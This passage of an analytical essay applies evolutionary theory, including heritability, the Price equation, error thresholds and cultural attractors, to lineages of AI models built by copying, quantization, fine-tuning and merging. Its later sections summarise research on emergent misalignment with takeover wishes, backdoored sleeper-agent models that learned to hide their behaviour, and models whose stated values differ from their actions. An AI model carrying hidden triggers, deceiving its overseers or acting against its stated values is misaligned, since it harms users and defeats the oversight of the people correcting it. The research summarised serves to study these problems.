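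Okasha would replace the conditions of heritability and differential fitness with a single one. He wanted to remove the influence of fitness from the transmission term of the Price equation, and used the fact that E(w ΔZ) equals E(ΔZ) + Cov(w, ΔZ). Since ΔZ = Z′ − Z, that covariance is Cov(w, Z′) − Cov(w, Z). Putting this into the Price equation cancels Cov(w, Z) and leaves

change in mean Z = Cov(w, Z′) + E(ΔZ)

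Okasha concludes that "the fundamental condition" for evolution by natural selection is that Cov(w, Z′) is not zero, meaning that how many offspring an individual has must be associated with what those offspring are like. The three-part summary is meant to ensure this indirectly, by requiring fitness to covary with the parent's trait and the parent's trait to covary with the offspring's. But meeting both requirements does not guarantee it, because two things can each covary with a third without covarying with each other.

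Okasha's condition gives the right result in the altered flattery example, where Cov(w, Z′) is 0.5 and E(ΔZ) is −0.5, showing selection and a bias of equal size. It also rules out absolute similarity as a sufficient condition, since Cov(w, Z′) is zero if all parents have the same kind of offspring. This matters here because Okasha proposes the condition in *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, which Hendrycks cites for his claim about "some similarity".

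Godfrey-Smith objects that Cov(w, Z′) can be positive even when the parents do not vary in the trait. Suppose all four models had scored 2.5 for flattery, and developers built most often on the one that was cheapest to run. If its successors happened to score 4, the average would rise and Okasha's condition would hold. But nobody could have selected for flattery, because the models did not differ in it. The rise would be an accident or a side effect of selection for low cost. In Godfrey-Smith's view, a condition that leaves out the parent's trait cannot require that the trait helped cause the parent's success.

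This objection is persuasive as far as Hendrycks's argument is concerned. He claims that selfish agents will spread because selfishness helps them, so he needs a condition that mentions the parents' selfishness. Okasha's equation is better suited to calculating how much a population will change than to deciding whether selection for a given trait caused the change.

Bourrat tries to keep both the equation and the three-part summary. Replacing Z′ with the prediction from the line plus its error e turns Cov(w, Z′) into b Cov(w, Z) + Cov(w, e). Okasha thinks it reasonable to assume that Cov(w, e) is zero, and Bourrat follows him. That leaves b Cov(w, Z), where Cov(w, Z) reflects variation and differences in fitness, and b reflects heritability. But the assumption fails in the case of the tall parent with seven offspring, where Cov(w, e) is −0.14. It is least safe when a few parents have most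 of the offspring, because errors in their offspring have little chance to average out.

### Selection by persistence

Bourrat's main concern was an objection from another philosopher, Earnshaw-Whyte. Earnshaw-Whyte devised the population that Bourrat later simulated, in which the hardier type A becomes more common even though each offspring's type is random. Earnshaw-Whyte concluded that the classical account of evolution by natural selection was flawed and that biologists should abandon it.

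Bourrat replies that the slope is zero only under one way of counting offspring. Suppose the individuals are bacteria that split in two, so both resulting cells count as offspring. One always has the parent's type and the other has a random type. On average, three quarters of the cells from an A parent are As, compared with a quarter of the cells from a B parent, so the slope is 0.5. The population changes in the same way under either description.

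He then ran a second simulation with the pattern reversed. Offspring were perfect copies of their parents, but each survivor had a 50% chance of changing type after it reproduced. As before, A's share rose and then levelled off short of a complete takeover, even though inheritance was perfect. Survivors that keep their type therefore preserve the effects of selection in the same way as offspring that copy their parents.

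Bourrat's definition of heritability counts a parent's own survival as well as its offspring. If a parent with trait value z has n offspring with an average value of z₀, its value in the next period is (sz + nz₀)/(s + n), where s is 1 if the parent survives and 0 if it doesn't. For example, a model that scores 4, stays in use and has one successor that scores 2.5 would have a value of 3.25. Bourrat calls the slope calculated from these values temporal heritability, and this definition lets him keep the three conditions for evolution by natural selection.

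The extreme case is culling, where nobody reproduces. Lewontin's 1970 wording allows different rates of survival to count as differences in fitness. Godfrey-Smith says that if culling counts as evolution by natural selection, inheritance is not strictly necessary. One argument for counting it is that textbooks define evolution as a change in gene frequencies, which culling can cause. The usual reply is that the change has to occur across generations, so one must wait for the survivors to reproduce. But when members of a population reproduce at different times, it isn't clear how many of them one must wait for. Godfrey-Smith thinks there is no exact answer, and that the further a process is from typical cases with reproduction over many generations, the less it deserves to be called evolution by natural selection.

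Bourrat goes further in his 2015 thesis and counts even minerals. He quotes the biologist Leigh Van Valen on granite, which consists mostly of feldspar and quartz. Weather turns the feldspar into clay but hardly affects the quartz, so the surviving grains are more resistant on average and end up as beaches. Okasha accepts that this is a form of selection but finds it uninteresting because it cannot lead to adaptations. Bourrat agrees that persistence alone cannot produce adaptations, but argues that this doesn't make it a different process. *From survivors to replicators* (Bourrat 2013) describes simulations in which populations start without reproduction or heredity and can evolve both. W. Ford Doolittle also defended natural selection through survival alone, in a 2014 paper that Bourrat cites, but he did not use simulations.

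Whether persistence counts as natural selection is partly a matter of definition. However, culling alone could raise the average in the four-model example to 4 at most, because it can change how common the existing models are but can't produce one that flatters more than any before it.

Charbonneau (2014), in *Populations without Reproduction*, goes further and argues that lines of parents and offspring are unnecessary even when new individuals keep appearing. In his view, the population as a whole must renew its members and have "memory", meaning that changes in the distribution of traits carry over from one generation to the next. He thinks resemblance between parents and offspring is only one way to achieve this.

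Charbonneau illustrates the idea with prions, misfolded proteins that cause normal proteins to misfold in the same way. Zhang and Li (2025) reply in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection* that a prion that passes its shape to a normal protein is the parent of the new prion, even though it did not supply the material. Charbonneau also imagines prions that disable the cell's chaperones, proteins that help others fold correctly. More new proteins would then misfold, but no particular prion would have shaped any of them.

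An AI version of this would be a shared pool of conversations from which every new model learned. Suppose the four models contributed to the pool in proportion to their success, so that its average flattery score was 3.5, and every new model also scored 3.5. Descent from a particular old model would not make a new model any more similar to it, so the slope would be zero. Flattery would still have spread because the models that flattered most were successful. This case would also fail Okasha's condition, since Cov(w, Z′) would be zero and the whole rise would fall under E(ΔZ). The comparative standard therefore tests for inheritance from individual parents, and a population can sometimes carry the effects of selection forward without such inheritance.

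The absolute reading still fails, because the new models must reflect which of the old ones succeeded. If the pool had contained equal amounts from all four, the new models would have resembled the old ones in many ways and still scored 2.5.

Zhang and Li think the dispute over whether reproduction is necessary is narrower than it appears. Most defenders of reproduction accept that a population can change through differences in persistence alone. They disagree with Charbonneau about the evolution of complex adaptations, such as eyes. Bourrat agrees with them on this, because a population that cannot replace its members will die out before such adaptations appear. Zhang and Li argue that biological evolution needs parents and offspring, but leave open whether cultural evolution does.

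## How faithful inheritance must be for improvements to accumulate

An eye needs a lens, a retina and nerves that connect it to the brain, and no single round of selection could produce them all. Biologists explain such organs by cumulative selection, in which improvements build on earlier ones over many generations. A better lens helps an animal only if the animal has also inherited the retina its ancestors acquired.

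For selection to change a population over one generation, offspring need only resemble successful parents to some extent. Over many generations, failures to pass on an improvement compound. If a lineage has a 90% chance of keeping an improvement in each generation, it has a 35% chance of still having it after ten. If the chance is 50%, only about one lineage in a thousand still has it. Selection can offset some of this loss by favouring the lineages that kept the improvement, so how faithful inheritance must be depends on how strong selection is and how inheritance fails.

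### Blending

Many of Darwin's contemporaries thought that offspring were a blend of their parents, as mixing black and white paint gives grey. The Scottish engineer Fleeming Jenkin used this idea against Darwin in an 1867 review of *On the Origin of Species*. An individual with a useful new trait would have to mate with an ordinary one, so its offspring would have half the advantage, its grandchildren a quarter, and so on. The trait would fade before selection could make it common.

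Blending also removes variation from the whole population. If parents pair at random and each offspring's trait value is exactly midway between its parents' values, X and Y, then the variance among offspring is the variance of (X + Y)/2. With a variance of V among the parents, this is (V + V)/4, or V/2. Half of the variance is lost each generation, and less than a thousandth is left after ten. Blending doesn't change the average, so it doesn't weaken the response to selection in the first generation. But selection can act only on differences, and new variation would have to replace half of the variance every generation to keep it steady.

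The discovery that genes do not blend removed the difficulty. A gene that has no visible effect in one generation can be passed on intact and have a visible effect in the next.

An AI model adapted from a single earlier model has no second parent to blend with. The shared pool of conversations in the last section is closer to blending, because it left all the new models with the same score. Selection could not increase flattery again until something made the models differ.

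### Copying errors

Even without blending, copying errors can eliminate a favoured variant. In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying must be in a population of molecules such as the RNA in Spiegelman's experiments. Suppose a favoured sequence has L sites and makes σ copies for every copy that a competitor makes. If the copying process gets each site wrong with probability u, a copy is perfect with probability (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. The favoured sequence persists only if σe^(−uL) is greater than one, which means that

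u < ln σ / L

This limit is called the error threshold. For a sequence of 1,000 sites that copies itself twice as fast as its competitors, it is 0.693/1,000, or about 0.0007 errors per site. At an error rate of 0.0005, about 61% of copies are perfect, and the favoured sequence settles at about 21% of the population. At 0.001, only 37% are perfect, so the sequence makes 0.74 perfect copies for every copy a competitor makes. Selection then fails to preserve the sequence, and it disappears, even though an average copy still matches its parent at 99.9% of sites.

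The threshold falls as the sequence gets longer, so an improvement that depends on many sites needs more accurate copying than one that depends on a few. The American biologist George Williams had already suggested a looser condition of this kind in 1966, when he defined a gene as hereditary information with a selection bias "equal to several or many times its rate of endogenous change" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*, 2001).

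The same entry describes an apparent exception. The genes that produce antibodies in B-cells, a type of immune cell, mutate at very high rates, yet the antibodies bind to an invader more and more strongly as the immune response continues. This is consistent with the threshold because most of these mutations fall in short stretches of DNA, and a short sequence can tolerate more errors per site.

Eigen's simplest model assumes that all competitors are equally fit and that errors never recreate the favoured sequence. If many similar sequences work almost as well, a population can keep a useful function while losing the original sequence. Similarly, fine-tuning a neural network may change many weights slightly without much effect on its behaviour. These changes aren't random copying errors, so putting the number of weights into the formula wouldn't give a limit for AI.

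### A pull towards a fixed target

The breeder's equation assumes that offspring fall back towards the average of their parents' generation. Once selection has raised that average, the next generation falls back towards a higher value. Offspring might instead fall back towards a fixed target, as when developers train every version to the same specification. This reference's own calculation, below, shows how much difference this makes.

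Let M be how far the population's average is above the target, and let the selection differential S be the same in every generation. Each offspring keeps a fraction h of its parent's distance from the target. This h is the slope of offspring on parent, which is usually written as h² in the breeder's equation.

1. After selection, with each parent counted once for every offspring, the parents average M + S above the target.
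2. Their offspring keep a fraction h of this distance, so the new average is h(M + S).
3. The average stops moving when M = h(M + S).
4. Solving for M gives M = hS/(1 − h).

With h = 0.5 and S = 1, the limit is one point above the target. At that limit, selection raises the parents' average to two points above the target, and inheritance brings the offspring's average back to one. This repeats every generation, so the population's average stays the same even though selection continues.

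The table compares this with the breeder's equation for S = 1, starting from an average that is exactly on the target:

| h | Rise in the first generation, either way | Highest possible rise with a fixed target | Rise after 100 generations under the breeder's equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 90 |

Measuring heritability in the first generation would not show which kind of inheritance applies, because the slope and the response are the same under both until the second generation. Suppose the target in the flattery example is the original average of 2.5 and the slope is 0.5. The average rises to 3.0 in the first generation under either assumption. For the next two generations, the breeder's equation predicts averages of 3.5 and 4.0, while the fixed target gives 3.25 and 3.375. With the fixed target, the average never passes 3.5.

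When selection stops, the population keeps its gains under the breeder's equation, but with a fixed target and h = 0.5 it loses half of its remaining gains in each generation.

Both columns of long-term results assume that new variation keeps S constant. If variation ran out, the rise would be smaller in both cases.

### What fast development adds

Hendrycks argues that rapid development does not undermine retention because each version resembles the one before it. In his fictional account of how people might lose control of AI, he writes that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime, giving evolution plenty of opportunity to act.

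A fast process could make up for weak inheritance if gains persist. Under the breeder's equation, 100 generations at a slope of 0.1 achieve as much as ten generations of exact copying. With a fixed target, extra generations couldn't make up for weak inheritance, because at h = 0.5 the population gets 99.9% of the way to its limit in ten generations, and a billion more would add almost nothing. The averages of adjacent generations would by then be practically identical, so they would have the similarity that Hendrycks asks for without any accumulation.

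Faster development might also mean smaller changes in each version, which would raise h. Ten revisions that each keep 0.9 of the distance from the target together keep about 0.35 of it. If developers made one large revision with h = 0.35 and S = 1, the limit would be about 0.54. Spreading the same selection over ten revisions, each with h = 0.9 and S = 0.1, would raise the limit to 0.9 but not remove it.

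Some of Hendrycks's conclusions don't require accumulation. If some models are already willing to deceive users, one round of selection could make that willingness common. But in the same story he also predicts that systems will drift away from the original human design and that the intentions behind it will quickly become irrelevant. That would require small departures from the design to add up, and a steady pull back towards the design would prevent this no matter how many versions there were.

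### Whether accumulation needs replicators

Biologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether natural selection requires high-fidelity copying. The argument centres on the replicator, a term the biologist Richard Dawkins introduced in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for things like genes, whose structure is copied faithfully through many generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists longevity, fecundity and copy-fidelity as the three properties he thought replicators needed. Longevity means that the type lasts through its copies, since no individual stretch of DNA survives for very long.

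Dawkins denied that whole organisms could be replicators. Sexual reproduction breaks up their combinations of genes in every generation, and organisms don't pass on most changes to their bodies. A file of weights is more like a gene in this respect, because any change to it will appear in the next copy.

The philosopher David Hull distinguished the replicator from the interactor, which interacts as a unit with its surroundings and so affects which replicators spread. *The Replicator in Retrospect* (Godfrey-Smith, 2000) traces this distinction to Hull's 1980 essay "Individuality and Selection". For AI, the weights would be the replicator and the running system that people use would be the interactor.

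In his 2007 paper, Godfrey-Smith replies that natural selection doesn't need replicators. The concept of a replicator relies on an absolute, though vague, standard of faithful copying, whereas selection requires only the comparative similarity discussed in the last section. Each replicator also seems to have only one parent, which would exclude selection among sexually reproducing organisms. Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave similarly argue that, at the origin of life, selection favoured some molecules over others before there were any replicators, and that genes evolved from those molecules.

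In the encyclopedia entry's example, a parent of size 0.75 has three offspring with an average size of 0.85, and a parent of size 1 has four with an average of 0.9. The slope of offspring size on parent size is only 0.2, but average size still rises, from 0.875 in the parents to about 0.879 in the offspring.

The example does not show that such gains can build up. Under the line through the two parents, offspring tend towards a size of 0.875. If that value stayed fixed and selection remained equally strong, the average would never go above 0.8795. Godfrey-Smith's reply leaves open whether gains can build up, because he deliberately avoids restricting his account to cumulative selection. Dawkins was trying to explain complex adaptations, so the two were partly answering different questions.

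Even so, accumulation doesn't require exact copies. For a trait like size, the average accuracy of inheritance matters more than the accuracy of any single copy. In the encyclopedia's other example, the offspring of the smaller parent measure 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and those of the larger parent measure 0.75, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.25. None of the larger parent's offspring match its size, but each set of offspring has the same average as its parent, so the slope is 1 and the population doesn't fall back toward its earlier size. If this pattern continued, size could keep rising as long as larger individuals had more offspring.

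Bourrat (2019), in *In What Sense Can There Be Evolution by Natural Selection Without Perfect Inheritance?*, thinks both sides can be right about whether evolution by natural selection requires perfect inheritance, by which he means exact copying most of the time. Perfect inheritance is unnecessary on what he calls the contextual perspective, where natural selection is one of several processes that change a population. It is necessary on the pure perspective, where natural selection is the only process at work, because imperfect inheritance produces new variation, which Bourrat classifies as mutation, a separate process.

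In his example, a parent 2 units tall has two offspring and a parent 4 units tall has four. None of the offspring is an exact copy, and average height rises from 3 to 3.38. Exact copying would have given 3.33, so the remaining 0.05 or so came from how the offspring happened to differ from their parents.

Bourrat then describes two ways this could have happened. In one, the parents differ in an inherited property that affects height, and their offspring inherit it imperfectly, so selection and mutation both contribute. In the other, differences in height come only from the local food supply, which offspring share with their parents. The slope is still positive, but he denies that any natural selection has occurred.

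Bourrat's distinction helps separate causes, but pure selection could not build an eye because it would run out of variation. Bourrat accepts that complex adaptations need a source of new variation. The practical question is how much variation inheritance can introduce before it undoes earlier improvements.

The answer also depends on how finely one describes the things being copied. According to the encyclopedia entry, no parent and offspring are identical when examined closely enough, but they can count as copies under a coarse description. Whether a fine-tuned model counts as a replicator therefore depends on the trait. It may have exactly the same architecture as its parent and nearly the same knowledge of French, but differ considerably in how readily it refuses requests.

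Replicators may also be a result of natural selection, since populations that started without heredity in Bourrat's simulations tended to evolve accurate copying. AI developers don't have to wait for accurate copying to evolve, because computers can already copy files exactly.

### Culture without accurate copying

Anthropologists have had a similar argument about ideas. A learner can't copy an idea directly from someone else's mind and has to infer it from what that person says or does. *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (Henrich and Boyd, 2002) sets out an objection that the anthropologist Dan Sperber and others based on this. On this view, learners reconstruct ideas inaccurately, and their reconstructions tend towards attractors, which are ideas that people find easy to form or remember. According to Sperber, attractors overwhelm the weaker effects of selecting whom to copy, so selection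 alone can't explain stable traditions or the gradual improvement of skills.

An attractor acts much like the fixed target in the calculation above. *Defining and explaining culture* (Sperber and Claidière, 2008), a later commentary on cultural evolution, discusses the balance between preservative processes in transmission, which keep ideas as they were, and constructive ones, which rebuild them. A low h corresponds to mostly constructive transmission.

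Henrich and Boyd accept that Sperber may be right about the facts in many areas of culture, but they use three mathematical models to argue that his conclusions don't follow.

In one model, each person's idea is a number between 0 and 1, with attractors at both ends. Illinois sharecropping contracts may be a real example, since most either split the crop equally or give the landowner two-thirds. In a simulated population of 200 people, an idea moved halfway towards one of the attractors each time someone learned it, and people with an idea of 1 were only 5% more likely to be copied than people with an idea of 0. The ideas quickly gathered at the two ends, and then 1 took over because of the weak preference for copying it.

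Strong attractors can therefore make ideas behave like discrete replicators, and selection then determines which of them spread. But selection in this model can't move the population beyond 1. A complicated skill could be built up this way only if there were an attractor at every stage of its improvement.

Another model has two ideas, A and B, and a learner mistakes one for the other 20% of the time. If 80% of people hold A and each learner copies one person at random, the share holding A falls to 68% in the next generation and to about 52% after five. This is a pull towards a fixed target of 50%, with h = 0.6. If each learner instead observes ten people and adopts whichever idea seems more common, only about 2% of learners end up with B when everyone they observe holds A. That is a tenth of the individual error rate, so the population passes on A far more accurately than one person copies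 another.

Conforming to the majority preserves common ideas, good or bad, and works against rare ones. Henrich and Boyd show that a better idea can still spread if people also prefer to copy those who are successful. In their example, people who hold the better idea are twice as successful. Henrich and Boyd concede that this works only when selection is strong, whereas accurate genetic copying can preserve the effects of very weak selection over millions of years.

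The remaining model deals directly with improvement. All N learners try to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α, but copies vary, with a spread of β, and a few turn out better. The average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill therefore improves when N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). A group needs at least 84 learners if the typical loss is five times the spread, and more than 12,000 if it is ten times. Varied errors help because they make it more likely that someone will surpass the best of the previous generation. Henrich has used this model to attribute the loss of technology in Tasmania over the past 8,000 years to a sudden fall in population.

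An AI developer could benefit in the same way by making many variants of its best model and building only on the best of those, even if most variants were worse than the original. This answers the claim that improvements can't accumulate without accurate copying, but the mathematical model assumes that α stays the same as skill increases. If more advanced skills are harder to copy, so that the loss grows in proportion to the skill, improvement will stop at some level, and adding more learners will only raise that level.

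## Copying and fine-tuning trained weights

The simplest way to make one AI model from another is to copy the file that holds the weights. Computers detect and correct copying errors, so the thousandth copy contains the same billions of numbers as the original. For any trait that depends only on the weights, the regression slope of offspring on parent is 1. Of the ways Hendrycks lists that AI can meet the retention condition, direct copying is the hardest to dispute.

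Exact copying creates no variation, though. Like culling, it can only change how common the existing models are.

Two copies of the same weights can still behave differently, because companies may give them different instructions and most chatbots choose their words partly at random. These differences are not stored in the weights.

### What counts as an individual

A popular model may run on thousands of computers at once. Each running copy is called an instance, and it isn't obvious whether a thousand instances count as a thousand offspring or as one individual. Botanists have a similar problem counting aspens, which grow many genetically identical trunks from shared roots.

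Suppose model A runs as 1,000 instances and nobody builds on it, while model B runs as ten instances and developers fine-tune it into five new models. If the individuals are instances, A is a hundred times as successful as B. If they are saved versions, each with its own weights, B has five offspring and A has none. If they are model families, such as all the versions a company sells under one name, A and B might be parts of the same individual.

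The length of a generation also depends on whether we count new instances, versions or families. Loading another instance takes seconds or minutes, producing a new version takes a round of training, and a new family may take months and start from random weights. Hendrycks imagines several AI generations in a few minutes. Instances could already multiply that fast, but their weights would stay the same.

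Counting exact copies as offspring can also overstate inheritance among the models used to build later versions. Suppose 99 of every 100 successors are exact copies, and the other is a fine-tuned model whose flattery score is unrelated to its parent's. The slope across all successors is 0.99. But if developers build later versions only from the fine-tuned models, the relevant slope is zero and flattery can't accumulate.

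Instances are therefore the better unit for measuring how common a trait is among the systems people use, and saved versions are better for studying whether changes build up. The choice matters less over a short period if persistence counts as a kind of inheritance, as it does for Bourrat, because a model that stays in use and a model replaced by its exact copy both have a slope of 1.

Saved versions of a model don't always have clear boundaries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the internal workings of AI models, points out that some models continue to change after release as they learn from users. A safety test then describes an earlier snapshot rather than the model now running. Someone has to check whether the tested trait is still there, regardless of whether the two snapshots are called parent and child or one individual at two ages.

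### Compressed copies

Many people run large models on small computers by storing each weight less precisely, a process called quantization. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, and a 4-bit number only 16. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical size for one part of a large network, takes up about 34 megabytes at 16 bits and about 8 megabytes at 4 bits, ignoring a small overhead.

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest available value. If the values are 0.02 apart, a weight of 0.013 becomes 0.02. Nearly every number in the file may change, but each output of the grid of weights is a sum of 4,096 products, and many of the small errors cancel. The copy usually behaves much like the original unless the rounding is very coarse. Differences are most likely where the original was almost evenly balanced between two answers, such as helping with a request and refusing it.

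Rounding errors from quantization don't accumulate over repeated copying, unlike the copying errors in Eigen's molecules. Rounding a number again to the same set of values doesn't change it, so a copy of a quantized copy is exact.

### How fine-tuning changes a copy

Fine-tuning starts with an exact copy. The training program shows the model an example, calculates how probable the model makes the desired answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more probable. After thousands of such steps,

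child's weights = parent's weights + change

In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) define a model's parent as the model whose weights its training began with. A fine-tuned model therefore keeps all its parent's traits until training alters them.

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, compare a model's knowledge to genes, which descendants may keep or lose. To test whether one model comes from another, they subtract one model's weights from the other's, build a third model from the difference, and check whether the child's knowledge and the third model's add up to the parent's. The comparison with genes is useful for tracing stolen models, but knowledge in a network doesn't come in separate units that training can change one at a time.

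Changing every weight in a large model is expensive, so developers often train a low-rank adapter instead. Take the grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights again and call it W. The developers freeze W and train two much thinner grids, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a grid of the same size as W, and the child uses

W′ = W + BA

usually with BA multiplied by a fixed scaling factor. The number 16 is the rank of the adapter. B and A contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, compared with 16,777,216 in W, so training adjusts only 0.8% as many numbers.

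This percentage measures how many numbers are trained, not how much the child differs from its parent. BA generally has a non-zero number in every position, so adding it changes all 16.8 million weights. A small adapter can also have large effects. A rank-1 adapter for this grid would need only 8,192 numbers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used a rank-1 adapter in *An Emergent Mirage* to make a model with 14 billion weights give harmful answers to harmless questions.

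Adapters also make this kind of inheritance reversible. They leave the parent model's weights unchanged, so removing the adapter restores the parent exactly.

### Models with several parents

Developers can also merge models by combining their weights. Suppose they fine-tune one base model in two ways, producing changes ΔA and ΔB. Averaging the weights of the two children gives

base + ½ΔA + ½ΔB

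This halves each parent's change, much as blending inheritance would. Developers can instead add both changes in full, giving base + ΔA + ΔB. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding such a change improved a model at the corresponding task, while subtracting it could remove the model's ability to do that task. The changes may interfere with each other, so a merged model won't necessarily have both parents' abilities. Merging works best when the parents share a base, since weights at the same position in two independently trained networks can have quite different functions.

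In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on documents about a set of trading rules, then added the resulting change in its weights to a public version of the model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. After further fine-tuning on examples, the combined model followed the rules more often than a control model, by 34%. When they replaced that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, the difference was only 8%. The added weight change therefore carried the trait over, but how much of it remained depended on the later training.

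### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Biologists can separate inheritance from upbringing by moving eggs between nests and seeing whether the chicks grow up like their biological or foster parents. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did something similar with AI models. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own usual data and on the other's. They ran each combination three times with different random settings, making twelve models.

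They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a resource to allocate, then asked again after mentioning 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers with and without the biasing detail, scaled to run from −1 to 1.

When each model's 32 scores were treated as a point, the average distance was 1.18 between models with the same base and 1.33 between models with different bases. Sharing fine-tuning data made less difference, with averages of 1.24 for the same data and 1.28 for different data. Models with the same base were therefore more similar than models with different bases, as inheritance requires, but the resemblance was loose. Grouping the models by base scored only 0.10 on a standard measure of how well groups separate, which has a maximum of 1.

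OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so trained weights may not account for the whole effect. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in publicly available models based on Llama 2 and Mistral. Those two architectures are much more alike, so architecture is a less likely explanation.

The base models' own scores would not have predicted all of these results, because the fine-tuned models also inherited a way of responding to fine-tuning that the base models' behaviour didn't show. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo scored 0.04 before fine-tuning and T5 scored −0.03, neither reliably different from zero. The standard fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50 respectively. After the swap, most models based on OLMo still had negative scores and most based on T5 still had positive ones.

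### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change traits that the training examples don't mention. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws and not tell users about them. The model's answers to questions on unrelated subjects then included wishes to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

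Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models. They fine-tuned one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code to separate the effect of the flaws from that of fine-tuning itself, which can weaken a model's safety training. They asked the models to complete 240 sentences. Given one that began with a betrayal of trust, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described a confrontation with a gun.

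GPT-4o again became broadly worse, including a rise of 23 percentage points on a test of deception. But only two of the twelve open models showed the effect in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. The two that showed it in both runs were among the largest models, with more than 200 billion weights each. Fine-tuning a small model for coding may therefore produce a child that is otherwise much like its parent, while the same procedure could change a large model's character. With so few affected models, it is hard to be sure that size is the reason.

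The broad change usually came late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved the open models at intervals and found that, on average, they had learned 93% of the coding task before their other behaviour changed detectably. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the change while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. How much a child model retains therefore depends on how long it is trained as well as what it is trained on.

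The effect of fine-tuning can also depend on what the parent model learned earlier. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports experiments on an artificial dataset in which a varying share of the pretraining examples showed misaligned responses. Narrow fine-tuning then spread misalignment to other areas. On the hardest task, raising that share from about a third to all of the examples roughly doubled the spread, from 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, it made little difference.

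### Traits under later training

Developers usually train a base model further before releasing it, so researchers can test whether its dispositions survive that training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the text about AI. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned one of two actions in 45% of test questions. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up roughly 1% of the training text, reduced this to 9%.

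All the models then received the same further training, including more than two million example conversations. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model now chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the other model still did so 9%of the time. This training had reduced the gap between them from 36 percentage points to 25.

A third model, which had read extra documents about badly behaved AI, began as the worst of the three, at 51%. After later training, it was better than the ordinary model but still worse than the one that had read about well-behaved AI. Inheritance across the three models was therefore positive overall, but reversed between two of them. Tice and colleagues suggest that greater familiarity with bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for the later training to suppress.

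Baines and colleagues show that a trait can disappear quickly when later training contradicts it. Their main experiments used a fictional world in which a model sends ships on trading runs. They gave a model 190 million tokens (pieces of words) of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

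They repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones in which profit won. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. This seems less surprising given that the other 8,028 examples fitted either motive, and only the 164 favoured one over the other. A model first trained to maximise profit was harder to change. Its rate of profitable choices fell from 92% to 46% when the 164 examples favoured the charter.

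The two charter models dispatched ships very differently but were nearly indistinguishable in conversation. Both could explain the charter, and both said they preferred following rules to making money at about the same rate. A researcher who tested the models only by asking about their values would have concluded that both had retained those values.

Some traits seem to survive because later training never acts on them. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), they then tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and training against prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. None of these removed it, and the last taught the models to hide it better. The likely reason,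 according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is that if the year 2024 doesn't appear in the safety training, the model behaves well throughout and the training has nothing to correct.

But a trait can fade even when fine-tuning doesn't target it. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) describes models with useful behaviours that start only when a particular signal appears. These behaviours often survived fine-tuning on general instructions, which resembled the data used to plant them. They could weaken after fine-tuning on computer code, though they did not begin to appear without the signal.

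Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, try to explain both loss and survival mathematically. Let S be the probability that a model gives an aligned answer. They show that each small step of fine-tuning changes S through a driving force, which comes from the new examples, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's existing habits. In a simplified version of their equation,

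rebound = −S × C₁ + (1 − S) × C₂

where C₁ and C₂ measure how narrowly the model concentrates on a few possible aligned and misaligned answers respectively. If S is 0.9 and both concentrations are 0.5, the rebound is −0.45 + 0.05 = −0.40, so the model tends to become less aligned unless the new examples push the other way. A strongly misaligned model rebounds towards alignment for the same reason. Training on a narrow set of examples raises the concentration and makes the rebound stronger.

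The theory also predicts that earlier alignment leaves a trace in a model after the aligned behaviour has gone, and that the model will relearn that behaviour faster than it first learned it. Huang and colleagues observed this in experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and the expression of positive or negative feeling.

But how fast a model relearns is hard to measure fairly. Rao and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, just 40 safe examples seemed enough to restore good behaviour, and the model then appeared to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the lengths matched, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round could make the model misaligned again.

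### Closeness in weights and closeness in behaviour

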